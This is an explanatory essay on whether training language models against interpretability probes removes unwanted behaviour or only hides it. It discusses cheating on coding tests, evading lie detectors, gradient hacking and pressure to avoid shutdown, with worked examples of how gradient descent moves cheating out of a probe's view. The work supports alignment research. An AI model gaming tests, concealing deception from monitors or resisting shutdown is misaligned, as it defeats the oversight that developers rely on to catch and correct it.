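# Can gradient descent defeat constraints based on interpretability?

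## What does it mean to train a model against its own internals?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually train a network by scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights to improve the score. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes between input and output, and look for concepts in them. To train a model against its own internals, developers use these internal numbers to measure an unwanted property, such as deception, and penalise high measurements during training. Researchers disagree over whether anyone should do this, because developers could instead use the same measurements to audit the finished model.

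### Activations, losses and rewards

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. These vectors are the model's activations. They vary with the input, whereas the model's weights change only during training.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a single number, the loss, which falls as the network does better, for example as it gives more probability to the word that really comes next. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The rule doesn't specify how the network should reach a low loss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal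 Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that two internal features that lower the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a scorer gives it a reward, and the update makes answers with higher rewards more probable. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a program that checks a sum, so it may not be possible to compute a gradient through it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, policy-gradient methods, which sample answers and use their rewards to estimate which way to move the weights. This is coarser guidance than a gradient through the scorer would give, because a reward of 0.3 for an entire answer does not indicate which activation to change.

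The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that maximising a learned reward alone can lead a model to exploit the scorer's errors. Developers therefore commonly add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, so that training maximises R − β·KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over many answers. Here R is the reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model (usually the same model before this round of training), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the trained model writes. If the trained model gives a word a probability of 0.5 where the reference gave 0.25, that word adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the log ratio for that answer. The penalty also helps keep the model's language from drifting and its earlier skills from fading. It compares only outputs, so the model's activations can change a good deal with little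 or no penalty if its words stay much the same.

### Probes and how to score them

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe, which most of the experiments on this question use. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe computes the score s = w·h + b, where h is an activation, w is a direction in the space of activations and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds the results. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (3, 1) scores 4 and the activation (0, 2) scores −3. If the threshold is zero, the probe flags only the first.

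The values of w and b come from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the model, stored the activations from a layer near the middle, and adjusted the probe until its scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The language model's weights did not change. In the simplest version, a prompt's score is the average of its tokens' scores. A nonlinear probe passes the activations through a small neural network before computing the final score, so the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts can curve. Google now runs probes of this family in the public version of Gemini, mainly because they use activations the model has already computed and so need little extra computation.

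A probe's output depends on the layer it reads and the data used to fit it. *Caught in the Act* (2025) tested linear probes for deception on several open models and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle ones. It also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that a linear probe could use to detect deception, so any single w is one of many possible choices. Kramár and colleagues found that probes on Gemini fitted to short prompts failed on long ones. No one had trained Gemini against those probes, so a probe's failure is not by itself a sign of evasion.

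Researchers mostly compare probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a deception probe gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one, and the deceptive answer scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

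AUROC ignores the threshold, but a monitor in use needs one. Subtracting 1 from all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89, yet a probe with its threshold at 0.5 no longer flags anything. A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that a busy system needs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of AI agents doing everyday tasks, replayed them through an open model, and fitted probes to detect misleading reports. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of honest ones, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

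### Ways of using internals in training

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, set out the main options in February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. The most direct is to add a probe's score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe into the network. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation h is the probe's weight vector w, so every update carries information about exactly how to lower the score, which is to move h in the direction opposite to w. Nanda describes these as "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

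*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) trains in this way against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The model writes answers, the probe scores each token, and a token with score s receives a penalty of max(0, 1 + s). A score of 2 gives a penalty of 3, a score of −0.5 gives 0.5, and a score of −1 or below gives none. A KL penalty on ordinary, harmless exchanges limits changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

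Developers can instead include the score in a reward, without passing gradients through the probe. Training then makes high-scoring answers rarer without directly optimizing the activations that produce the score. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, for retracting or correcting its own doubtful claims. As a further safeguard, the probes read the original model's activations as it processes the answer, rather than the student's. A change in the student's internal encoding therefore affects the reward only if it changes the text.

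Another approach alters the activations during training, by adding a vector to them or deleting a direction. In preventative steering, developers add a vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while they fine-tune the model on data that would teach the trait, then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights should not need to learn it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models and found effects well beyond the target trait. At full strength, a vector for hallucination left hallucination at 70% or more on every model, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The fine-tuning data had itself weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mostly have offset that damage.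 Each figure comes from a single run, but the results still show that a direction named for one concept can carry others.

Nanda's last option is to combine any of these methods with regularly refitting the interpretability tool. Libon and colleagues compare frozen probes, which keep their initial w and b throughout, with probes that they update after every change to the model. If the model's encoding of a concept shifts, an updated probe can adjust to it, while a frozen probe keeps measuring position along its old direction, even if that direction now represents something else.

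### Carrying a concept and using it

A successful probe shows that a network carries information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that probes find. A linear probe on BERT's activations identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When the researchers deleted the directions that carried this information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting the directions for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 90%. From the layer where the directions were deleted onward, BERT relied on parts of speech but didn't need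 phrase boundaries, though an earlier layer may already have used them.

The original deletion method was imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random deletions did more damage than the method's own deletions in two of three tests, which weakens conclusions drawn from any one property. Newer methods removed the target information more cleanly and passed the same comparison with random deletions, so the basic test of removing a concept and observing the behaviour is still valid.

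This distinction matters in hiring. A model that screens CVs may well represent an applicant's gender, if only because it has read the name, and this does no harm as long as its decision doesn't depend on gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little race or gender bias in simple tests where the prompt warned against it. When they added realistic detail, such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. They then found the directions for race and gender in open models and, as each model ran, moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along those directions, which reduced most of the gaps to below 1%. A probe for gender would presumably have fired in both the simple and the realistic tests, and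 only the models' decisions showed when they were relying on gender.

Fel and colleagues describe two kinds of training rule. Expression rules limit how far a concept appears in the model's outputs or activations, while reliance rules limit how far it affects the model's decision. The right choice depends on the case. Banning a concept entirely can be a mistake, because a model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it.

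### Five senses of "still detectable"

After training a model against a probe, researchers often report whether the concept is still detectable, but this means little unless they name the detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, ordered by how much of the original monitor may change.

| Level | Detector | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Original probe, unchanged | The monitor that developers already had still works |
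| L2 | Refitted linear probe, same layer | The concept still has a linear form, perhaps along a new direction |
| L3 | Refitted nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer still contains the information in some form |
| L4 | Probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the network |
| L5 | A different model that examines the input or output | The property shows in the text, whatever the internals contain |

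A concept can become harder to detect at one level while remaining easy to detect at another. Fel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, OLMo-3-7B, with a penalty on its reliance on a sycophancy direction. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a freshly fitted linear probe still separated the examples perfectly. A linear probe (L2) can also fail where a nonlinear one (L3) succeeds. Suppose a concept is present exactly when two entries of an activation have the same sign. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but a small neural network can easily separate them.

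Success at a later level is also less useful in practice. Refitting the probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know which texts are dishonest. And a developer who keeps using the old probe doesn't benefit just because a better one could exist.

### What a low penalty leaves open

Libon and colleagues ran into the central problem when they trained against frozen probes. The activations crossed to the harmless side of the boundary, but the model kept answering harmful requests. This can happen if training shifts every activation by the same amount against w. All scores fall and the penalty reaches zero, but harmful answers still score above harmless ones, so the AUROC doesn't change. Later layers can correct for a constant shift, so the output need not change either.

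The penalty can also fall because it no longer applies. When Fel and colleagues repeated the probe training for longer, activations grew in size until many tokens passed a cut-off of twice the original model's median. The training code excluded tokens above this cut-off, so they added nothing to the loss, whatever they encoded. In other long runs, where the score served as a reward and came from a frozen copy of the original model, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores but were of little use.

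Behaviour can also improve while the concept remains detectable. When Libon and colleagues kept updating their probes, harmful compliance and dishonesty both fell, but a new linear probe could still detect each property about as well as in the original model. An experiment therefore has to measure behaviour by judging answers to prompts not used in training, and separately test, at a stated level, whether the concept is still readable.

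## Why might training hide a behaviour instead of removing it?

When Libon and colleagues trained against frozen probes, the scores improved but the harmful behaviour continued. Some AI safety researchers had warned of this outcome for years. Their argument depends on conditions that only some training runs meet.

### Two statements of the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Yudkowsky wrote that when developers train against a detector of unaligned thoughts (roughly, thoughts that serve ends the developers don't want), they push partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". He doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

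This matters to him because, as he argues in item 26, developers could learn that a medium-strength model is planning to kill people without learning how to build a stronger model that isn't. Training against the detector is the obvious way to try to fix the problem, and in item 27 he gives his reason for distrusting that approach.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produces the output or on the interpretability technique used to analyse that method. Developers use the technique to find out that a model is misbehaving. His main concern is that if training defeats the technique, they also lose their means of noticing that the training has failed.

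Mowshowitz, responding to OpenAI's experiments on models' written reasoning, extends the rule to indirect uses of a monitor. Developers might keep a monitor's score out of the reward and use it only to find and fix flaws in the training tasks that let the model cheat. The remaining flaws would be the ones the monitor misses, and the model would keep learning to exploit them. OpenAI's researchers also raised this possibility, but they had found no evidence of it at the time.

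### Goodhart's law

Both writers are applying an older idea from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known wording, from a 1997 discussion of examinations, is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo credit to Strathern in their research glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. For a deception probe, the measure is the probe's score and the goal is a model that doesn't deceive.

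*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can diverge from its goal into four types. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only that the measure be imperfect. If the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the goal, selecting for high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, a case that scores 4 above average on M will on average be only 2 above average on G. Selection still improves G, but by less than the rise in M.

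*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious. It occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, describes this type as especially worrying because the relationship can break down sharply and with little warning. A probe can fail this way because developers fit it to the original model's activations, and training can move the activations well outside the range it was fitted on.

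In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which changes the measure without changing what students have learned. Training directly through a probe comes close to this, because the gradient shows how to change the probe's reading whether or not the behaviour changes too. Milder cases are common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers run long. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

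In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals works against the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments, because they judged their models too weak for such strategies.

Optimising a measure tends to ruin it (Goodhart's law), but not always. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. Too much optimisation may merely stop helping (their weak form of the law) or do harm (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds formal cases, including a benign one in which the measure stays informative under optimisation. Predicting what will happen to a particular probe requires knowing something about the probe and the rest of the training.

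### Four premises

For training against a probe, the argument needs four premises.

1. The rest of the training objective rewards the unwanted behaviour. A coding model may earn full marks, for example, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.
2. The probe detects only some of the ways in which the network could encode that behaviour.
3. Small weight changes lead from the present encoding to one the probe misses, without giving up much reward on the way.
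4. Nothing else in the objective favours dropping the behaviour over re-encoding it.

If all four hold, re-encoding the behaviour scores better than removing it, because both bring the penalty to zero but only re-encoding keeps the reward. Training may still remove the behaviour, since removal may be much easier to reach. Mowshowitz himself thinks that fooling a monitor is a harder solution to find than behaving well, and that training tends to find good behaviour first and deception only after much more optimisation pressure.

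### An example with two numbers

Suppose a network's activation has two entries, x and y. The activation is (0, 0) when the model works honestly and (2, 0) when it cheats. The probe computes the score s = x − 1 and fires when s is above zero, meaning x exceeds 1. Later layers add x and y, and the model cheats when the sum exceeds 1.

Suppose the task rewards full-blown cheating most, so that the task loss is (2 − x − y)², which is zero when x + y = 2. The probe penalty takes Libon and colleagues' form, max(0, 1 + s), which here equals max(0, x). Training can bring this penalty to zero by ending the cheating or by moving the cheating to (0, 2).

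| Outcome | Activation | Penalty | Task loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, before training | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheating ends | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheating continues, re-encoded | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is the same for the honest model and the re-encoded cheat. The original probe also scores both at −1, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. A refitted probe that computes y − 1 scores the cheat at 1 and the honest model at −1, which separates them perfectly.

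Gradient descent finds the re-encoding without any search. Suppose the activation starts at (2, 0) and the step size is 0.1. The task loss is flat at that point, so only the penalty has an effect, and the first step moves the activation to (1.9, 0). The sum is now below 2, so the task loss pushes both entries up while the penalty keeps pushing x down. The next two steps reach (1.82, 0.02) and about (1.75, 0.05). The activation continues this way until it settles close to (0, 2). The sum never drops below 1.75, so the model never stops cheating.

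The example adjusts the activation directly, which is a simplification. Real training adjusts weights, and each weight change moves the activations for many inputs at once, which can make it harder to shift an activation as neatly as in the example.

### What changes if a premise is false

If the task doesn't reward cheating (premise 1), only the penalty acts. It moves x from 2 to 0, nothing raises y, and the cheating ends. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?*, a reply to Mowshowitz on the Alignment Forum, uses this reasoning to propose that developers could train against interpretability tools as long as they do no capability training during or after that stage, because capability training would teach the model to misbehave again in a sneakier way. The reply also advises developers to run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before the interpretability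 training.

It may be difficult to make sure that nothing rewards the behaviour. A KL penalty can reward it by accident. If the reference model already cheats, and the penalty applies to the prompts on which it cheats, the trained model is penalised for becoming honest. Nate Soares describes a deeper obstacle in *Deep Deceptiveness*. In his view, a capable AI would deceive people because deception serves its objectives, not because of a single "deception" property inside it. Even if developers penalise every thought that looks deceptive, deception will still serve those objectives, and harmless-looking steps of reasoning may combine to produce it.

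If the probe detects every encoding (premise 2), re-encoding doesn't reduce the penalty. In the example, such a probe would read x + y. Cheating then stops only if the penalty outweighs the reward, which here requires a multiplier above 2. With a smaller multiplier, the model keeps cheating, but the probe keeps firing, so developers know about it. Steven Byrnes (2026) allows for interpretability so refined that problematic thoughts have "nowhere to hide", but calls it a long shot, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. A single linear probe is very far from that standard, because it reads only one of the many deception directions that *Caught in the Act* found.

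Training may also be unable to reach a better encoding that exists (premise 3). Suppose the later layers read only x. Raising y a little then does nothing for the task, so the gradient for y is zero, and training can't move the cheating into y unless it also changes the later layers to read y. Real networks have thousands of entries per activation and train all their layers together, so training is probably rarely blocked completely.

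Byrnes describes another way to keep training from hiding a behaviour, in which the training signal never changes the part of the system that the tool reads. He thinks human compassion works like this. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward signal. The signal changes what people want, but their beliefs mostly change in response to evidence, so the bad feeling doesn't directly make the belief harder to read. Language models lack this separation, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's argument is entirely right about them. He later added that even in the brain-like design, if the system already happens to contain a deceptive plan that the tool doesn't detect, rewards will reinforce that plan whenever the system tries it.

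Premise 4 fails when some other part of training opposes the behaviour itself. Developers could add a judge that reads the finished code and penalises cheating however the network encodes it. In the example, this is a penalty proportional to x + y, and once it exceeds 2 per unit, the model stops cheating even with x at zero. But developers use probes largely for behaviour that they can't reliably recognise in the output, which is where a judge of the output is weakest.

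### Evasion without a schemer

The cheating in the example ends up at (0, 2) without any wish to deceive, because each small step towards it lowers the loss. The same arithmetic would apply even if the network contained no information about the probe. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made a similar point about the OpenAI experiments in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. Hobbhahn took them as evidence that misalignment probably doesn't come from a model being "evil", since the model had just found an unintended way to do better at its task.

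Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) describes a different possibility, in which a deceptive model understands how training will update it and deliberately acts to shape the update. The model might check whether its goal has changed and fail badly at the task if so, so that every small change to the goal would raise the loss. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains why this is hard in ordinary supervised training. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once according to its effect on the loss, so if a circuit raises the loss to steer the update, the update weakens that circuit too. The essay reports failed attempts to build small gradient hackers by hand, but suggests they are more feasible in reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs affect the data it learns from next. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*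 (2026) also concludes that current models would struggle to resist supervised fine-tuning meant to bring out abilities they are hiding. These obstacles arise because a gradient hacker has to work against the gradient. They don't protect a probe from ordinary evasion, in which the gradient itself moves the cheating out of the probe's view, as in the two-number example.

### Are internals a special case?

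Neel Nanda replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this argument would apply to all training, since all training picks some proxy for good behaviour and applies optimisation pressure to it. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, but many reject it for the model's written reasoning. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs and forbid it on internals. He thinks whether to train on internals depends on empirical facts that researchers don't yet have.

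The four premises do fit ordinary training on human ratings. The objective may reward a wrong answer that sounds right, raters catch only some of the errors, and a model can learn to make the kind they miss. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts the parallel but draws the opposite conclusion from Nanda's. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that he considers training on human ratings a terrible alignment method, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to see. The essay's own position is closer to Nanda's. It argues that training on proxies made today's models mostly helpful and honest, though it also lists cheating on tasks and overselling unfinished work among their systematic failures.

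A commenter on Nanda's post answered that training on internals leaves developers with nothing further to check. If training on outputs goes wrong, they can still examine the written reasoning and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, the activations may just have become unreadable. Nanda replied that one way of reading internals may fail while others still work. A nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails, and so may an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

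The two-number example partly supports Nanda, because a refitted probe finds the cheating at once. But refitting requires labelled examples of cheating, which the original probe can no longer supply.

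## What does relative optimisation power mean?

Relative optimisation power compares the two effects in Yudkowsky's warning, evading detection and really dropping the behaviour. The comparison covers how strongly training pushes towards each effect and which routes to it training can reach. The outcome depends mainly on how much the task rewards the behaviour, the weight of the penalty, the detector's miss rate, how common undetected misbehaviour is at the start, how much re-encoding would harm the model's other abilities, and how far training may move the model.

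### Putting numbers on the incentives

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran an experiment in which most of these quantities are explicit. They trained language models on questions with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Simulated raters preferred the deceptive answer unless a lie detector flagged it. The detector was a linear probe on the model's middle layer. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the model still had an incentive to tell lies that the detector would miss.

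Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies. The average reward for lying is then 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. If training could only change how often a model lies, even a poor detector would give honesty the higher average reward. But training can also teach the model which lies the detector misses, and each of those gets a reward of 2, however few there are.

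A low miss rate still helps, because it makes undetected lies harder to learn. In one version of the training, the model wrote its own answers, and a reward model, a second network trained on the raters' choices, scored them. When the detector catches 90% of lies, the reward model can learn what an undetected lie looks like from only the remaining 10% of lies in the data. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this is why their models stayed honest with a good detector.

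The miss rate can also change during training, even if nothing rewards evasion. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe's performance while reinforcement learning improved a model's coding. The original probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A miss rate measured only before training may therefore become inaccurate.

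Re-encoding can damage the model's other abilities, and the size of the damage varies with the task. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2026) calls this damage an "obfuscation tax" and reports that evading monitors made a model worse at writing database queries, a complex task. The tax was close to zero for the models that evaded Libon and colleagues' frozen probes. Mistral 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.56 to 0.54, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.61 to 0.60.

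The number and size of the steps and any KL penalty limit how far training can move the model. The effect of a KL penalty depends on which prompts it covers as well as its weight. Libon and colleagues' penalty covered only harmless exchanges, so it did not penalise changes to the answers to harmful requests. A KL penalty on the prompts where the model misbehaves has a different effect, which a small example can show exactly.

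### A worked example with 32 answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding model answers a problem 32 times. Sixteen answers are cheats that the probe detects, 15 are honest, and one is a cheat that the probe misses. Every cheat passes all the tests and earns 1.0, but the penalty takes 0.5 from each one the probe detects. The honest answers pass fewer tests and earn 0.6.

Training maximises the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one kind of answer to another can't improve the total. For this to be true, R − b·log(π/π₀) must be the same for every kind of answer, where R is the reward, π₀ the share before training and π the share after it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the result:

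π ∝ π₀ · exp(R/b)

Each kind of answer ends up with a share proportional to its starting share times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At b = 0.2, the detected cheats come to 0.5 × exp(2.5), or about 6.1. The honest answers come to 0.469 × exp(3), or about 9.4, and the undetected cheat to 0.031 × exp(5), or about 4.6. Dividing each by the total of 20.1 gives 30%, 47% and 23%.

| KL weight b | Detected cheats | Honest answers | Undetected cheats | Share of all cheats detected |
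|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 47% | 3% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 49% | 7% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 47% | 23% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 20% | 72% | 10% |
| 0.05 | under 1% | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

With the same probe and the same penalty, honest answers are the most common kind after training at b = 0.2, but most answers are undetected cheats at b = 0.1. The probe's output for any given answer doesn't change, but its detection rate falls from 94% to 10% because training has made the cheats it can detect rare and the one it misses common.

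To find the point where the undetected cheat overtakes honesty, divide one share by the other. The total cancels, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, so the comparison needs only the two rewards and the two starting shares. Honest answers start out 15 times as common, and the undetected cheat earns 0.4 more. It overtakes them when

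0.4/b > ln 15

which means when b is below about 0.148. The left side is the reward advantage of evasion, scaled by how freely training may move the model, and the right side is honesty's head start. Dividing the left by the right gives relative optimisation power as a single number for this example. It is 0.74 at b = 0.2 and 1.48 at b = 0.1, and evasion overtakes honesty when it exceeds 1.

### How each quantity moves the crossover

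If honest answers still make up 47% at the start, a rarer undetected cheat lowers the value of b at which the crossover happens, but only slowly, because that value depends on the logarithm of the cheat's frequency.

| Undetected cheats at the start | They overtake honesty when b is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 0.148 |
| 1 in 320 | 0.080 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.047 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.031 |

Making the cheat about 31,000 times rarer lowers the crossover by a factor of only about five. This supports a warning in *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a LessWrong post about using probe scores as rewards. The post argues that even if a probe were so good that only one sampled answer in 10,000 was a lie it missed, enough reinforcement learning would still find and strengthen that lie. After all, reinforcement learning already teaches models to solve problems that the untrained model would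 be unlikely to solve in 10,000 attempts.

However, training can't reinforce an answer before the model produces it. At 32 answers per batch, a cheat with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each answer shows up about once every 310 batches, so a short run might end before the cheat has any effect. The formula gives the optimum, which a real run may not reach. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, models could stay honest even though an undetected lie earned 1 more than the truth. At the default KL weight of 0.1, a perfect reward model and unlimited training would make undetected lies end up more common than the truth, unless the truth started out more than exp(10), or about 22,000, times as common.

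A heavier penalty doesn't move the crossover in this example. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 at b = 0.2 cuts detected cheats from 30% to 3%, while honest answers rise from 47% to 65% and undetected cheats from 23% to 32%. Cheating falls overall, but the ratio of honest answers to undetected cheats stays the same because the penalty applies only to detected cheats.

Real penalties can do better if they vary with the probe's score instead of applying only above a threshold. Cundy and Gleave found that many lies that scored below the threshold still scored well above truthful answers. A graded penalty would reduce the reward for those lies too, so increasing its weight would narrow their advantage.

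Making honest answers earn more has a larger effect here. If they earned 0.8 instead of 0.6, perhaps because developers had made the problems easier to solve properly, the crossover would fall from 0.148 to 0.074. At b = 0.1, honest answers would then make up 65% of the total instead of 20%. An obfuscation tax of 0.2 on the undetected cheat would move the crossover by the same amount. If the two rewards were equal, the undetected cheat would never overtake honest answers, because answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at every b.

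### Three ways of stating the condition

One broad account of relative optimisation power, from a LessWrong discussion in July 2026, is that evasion depends on how far a model can obscure the relevant features without damaging its own cognition, and on how strong the pressure is to keep those features. Avoiding shutdown is a hard case on this account because continuing to run helps with almost any goal, so a simple probe has to withstand strong pressure.

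This version explains why re-encoding was easy in Libon and colleagues' experiments and hard when models had to write database queries. But it doesn't explain why the outcomes differ between b = 0.2 and b = 0.1 in the worked example, where the undetected cheat loses no ability and the task gives the same reward for cheating in both cases. It leaves out honesty's initial advantage and the limit on how far training may move the model.

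In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well on the task only by breaking a constraint, the constraint must be very robust. If the model could also do well in an acceptable way, the constraint needs only to be "more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". Goodfire's *Intentional design* similarly recommends not fighting gradient descent, for example by blocking the update for a concept that the training data require the model to learn.

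Nanda's condition is the crossover inequality rearranged. The constraint's robustness is b·ln 15, the KL penalty for making undetected cheats as common as honest answers. The honest alternative is dispreferred by 0.4, the reward the model gives up by choosing it. The constraint holds at b = 0.2, where its robustness of 0.54 exceeds 0.4, but fails at b = 0.1, where its robustness is 0.27.

Experiments broadly fit this condition. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong literature review, compares two whose results seem to conflict. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for producing harmful text that a probe missed. No honest answer could earn a high reward, and the model learned to evade the probe. Prasad and colleagues' model could earn its reward honestly, by stating what it knew and admitting when it didn't know, and their probes kept working.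 As in *RL-Obfuscation*, the small network in *Toy model of activation obfuscation* had no way to succeed without the penalised feature, and it learned to hide that feature. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

The condition is hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance how robust a probe is in a real network. It also covers only whether the constraint holds, not how many cheats get past the probe. Even where the constraint holds at b = 0.2, nearly a quarter of the answers are cheats that the probe misses.

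*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (williawa, LessWrong, March 2026) compares methods by how much misalignment they remove for each unit of interpretability they destroy. Williawa accepts Yudkowsky's claim that training does both, but argues that the ratio can vary enormously. In williawa's example, an accurate probe flags reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) in 16 of 32 answers and misses very few cheats among the other 16. Reinforcement learning can only select among behaviours that the model already shows, so it should mostly strengthen real honesty.

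The worked example, which is this scenario with one missed cheat, shows where the reasoning can fail. Reinforcement learning typically strengthens each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average, which here is 0.5625. Each honest answer exceeds it by only 0.0375, and the missed cheat by 0.4375. In the first update, the 15 honest answers together get 56% of the positive reinforcement and the single cheat gets 44%. If all 16 unflagged answers earned the same reward, the honest answers would receive 15/16 of the reinforcement, or about 94%.

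The balance worsens as training continues. Once undetected cheats are more than a quarter as common as detected ones, the average reward rises above 0.6, so honest answers score below average and training starts to make them less common. If each answer's share grows in proportion to its advantage, longer training without a KL penalty changes the mix of answers in the same way as lowering b. The share of honest answers rises slightly, from 47% to just under 50%, and then falls. This agrees with Mowshowitz's expectation that training finds good behaviour first and deception later, although the gain in honesty here is very small.

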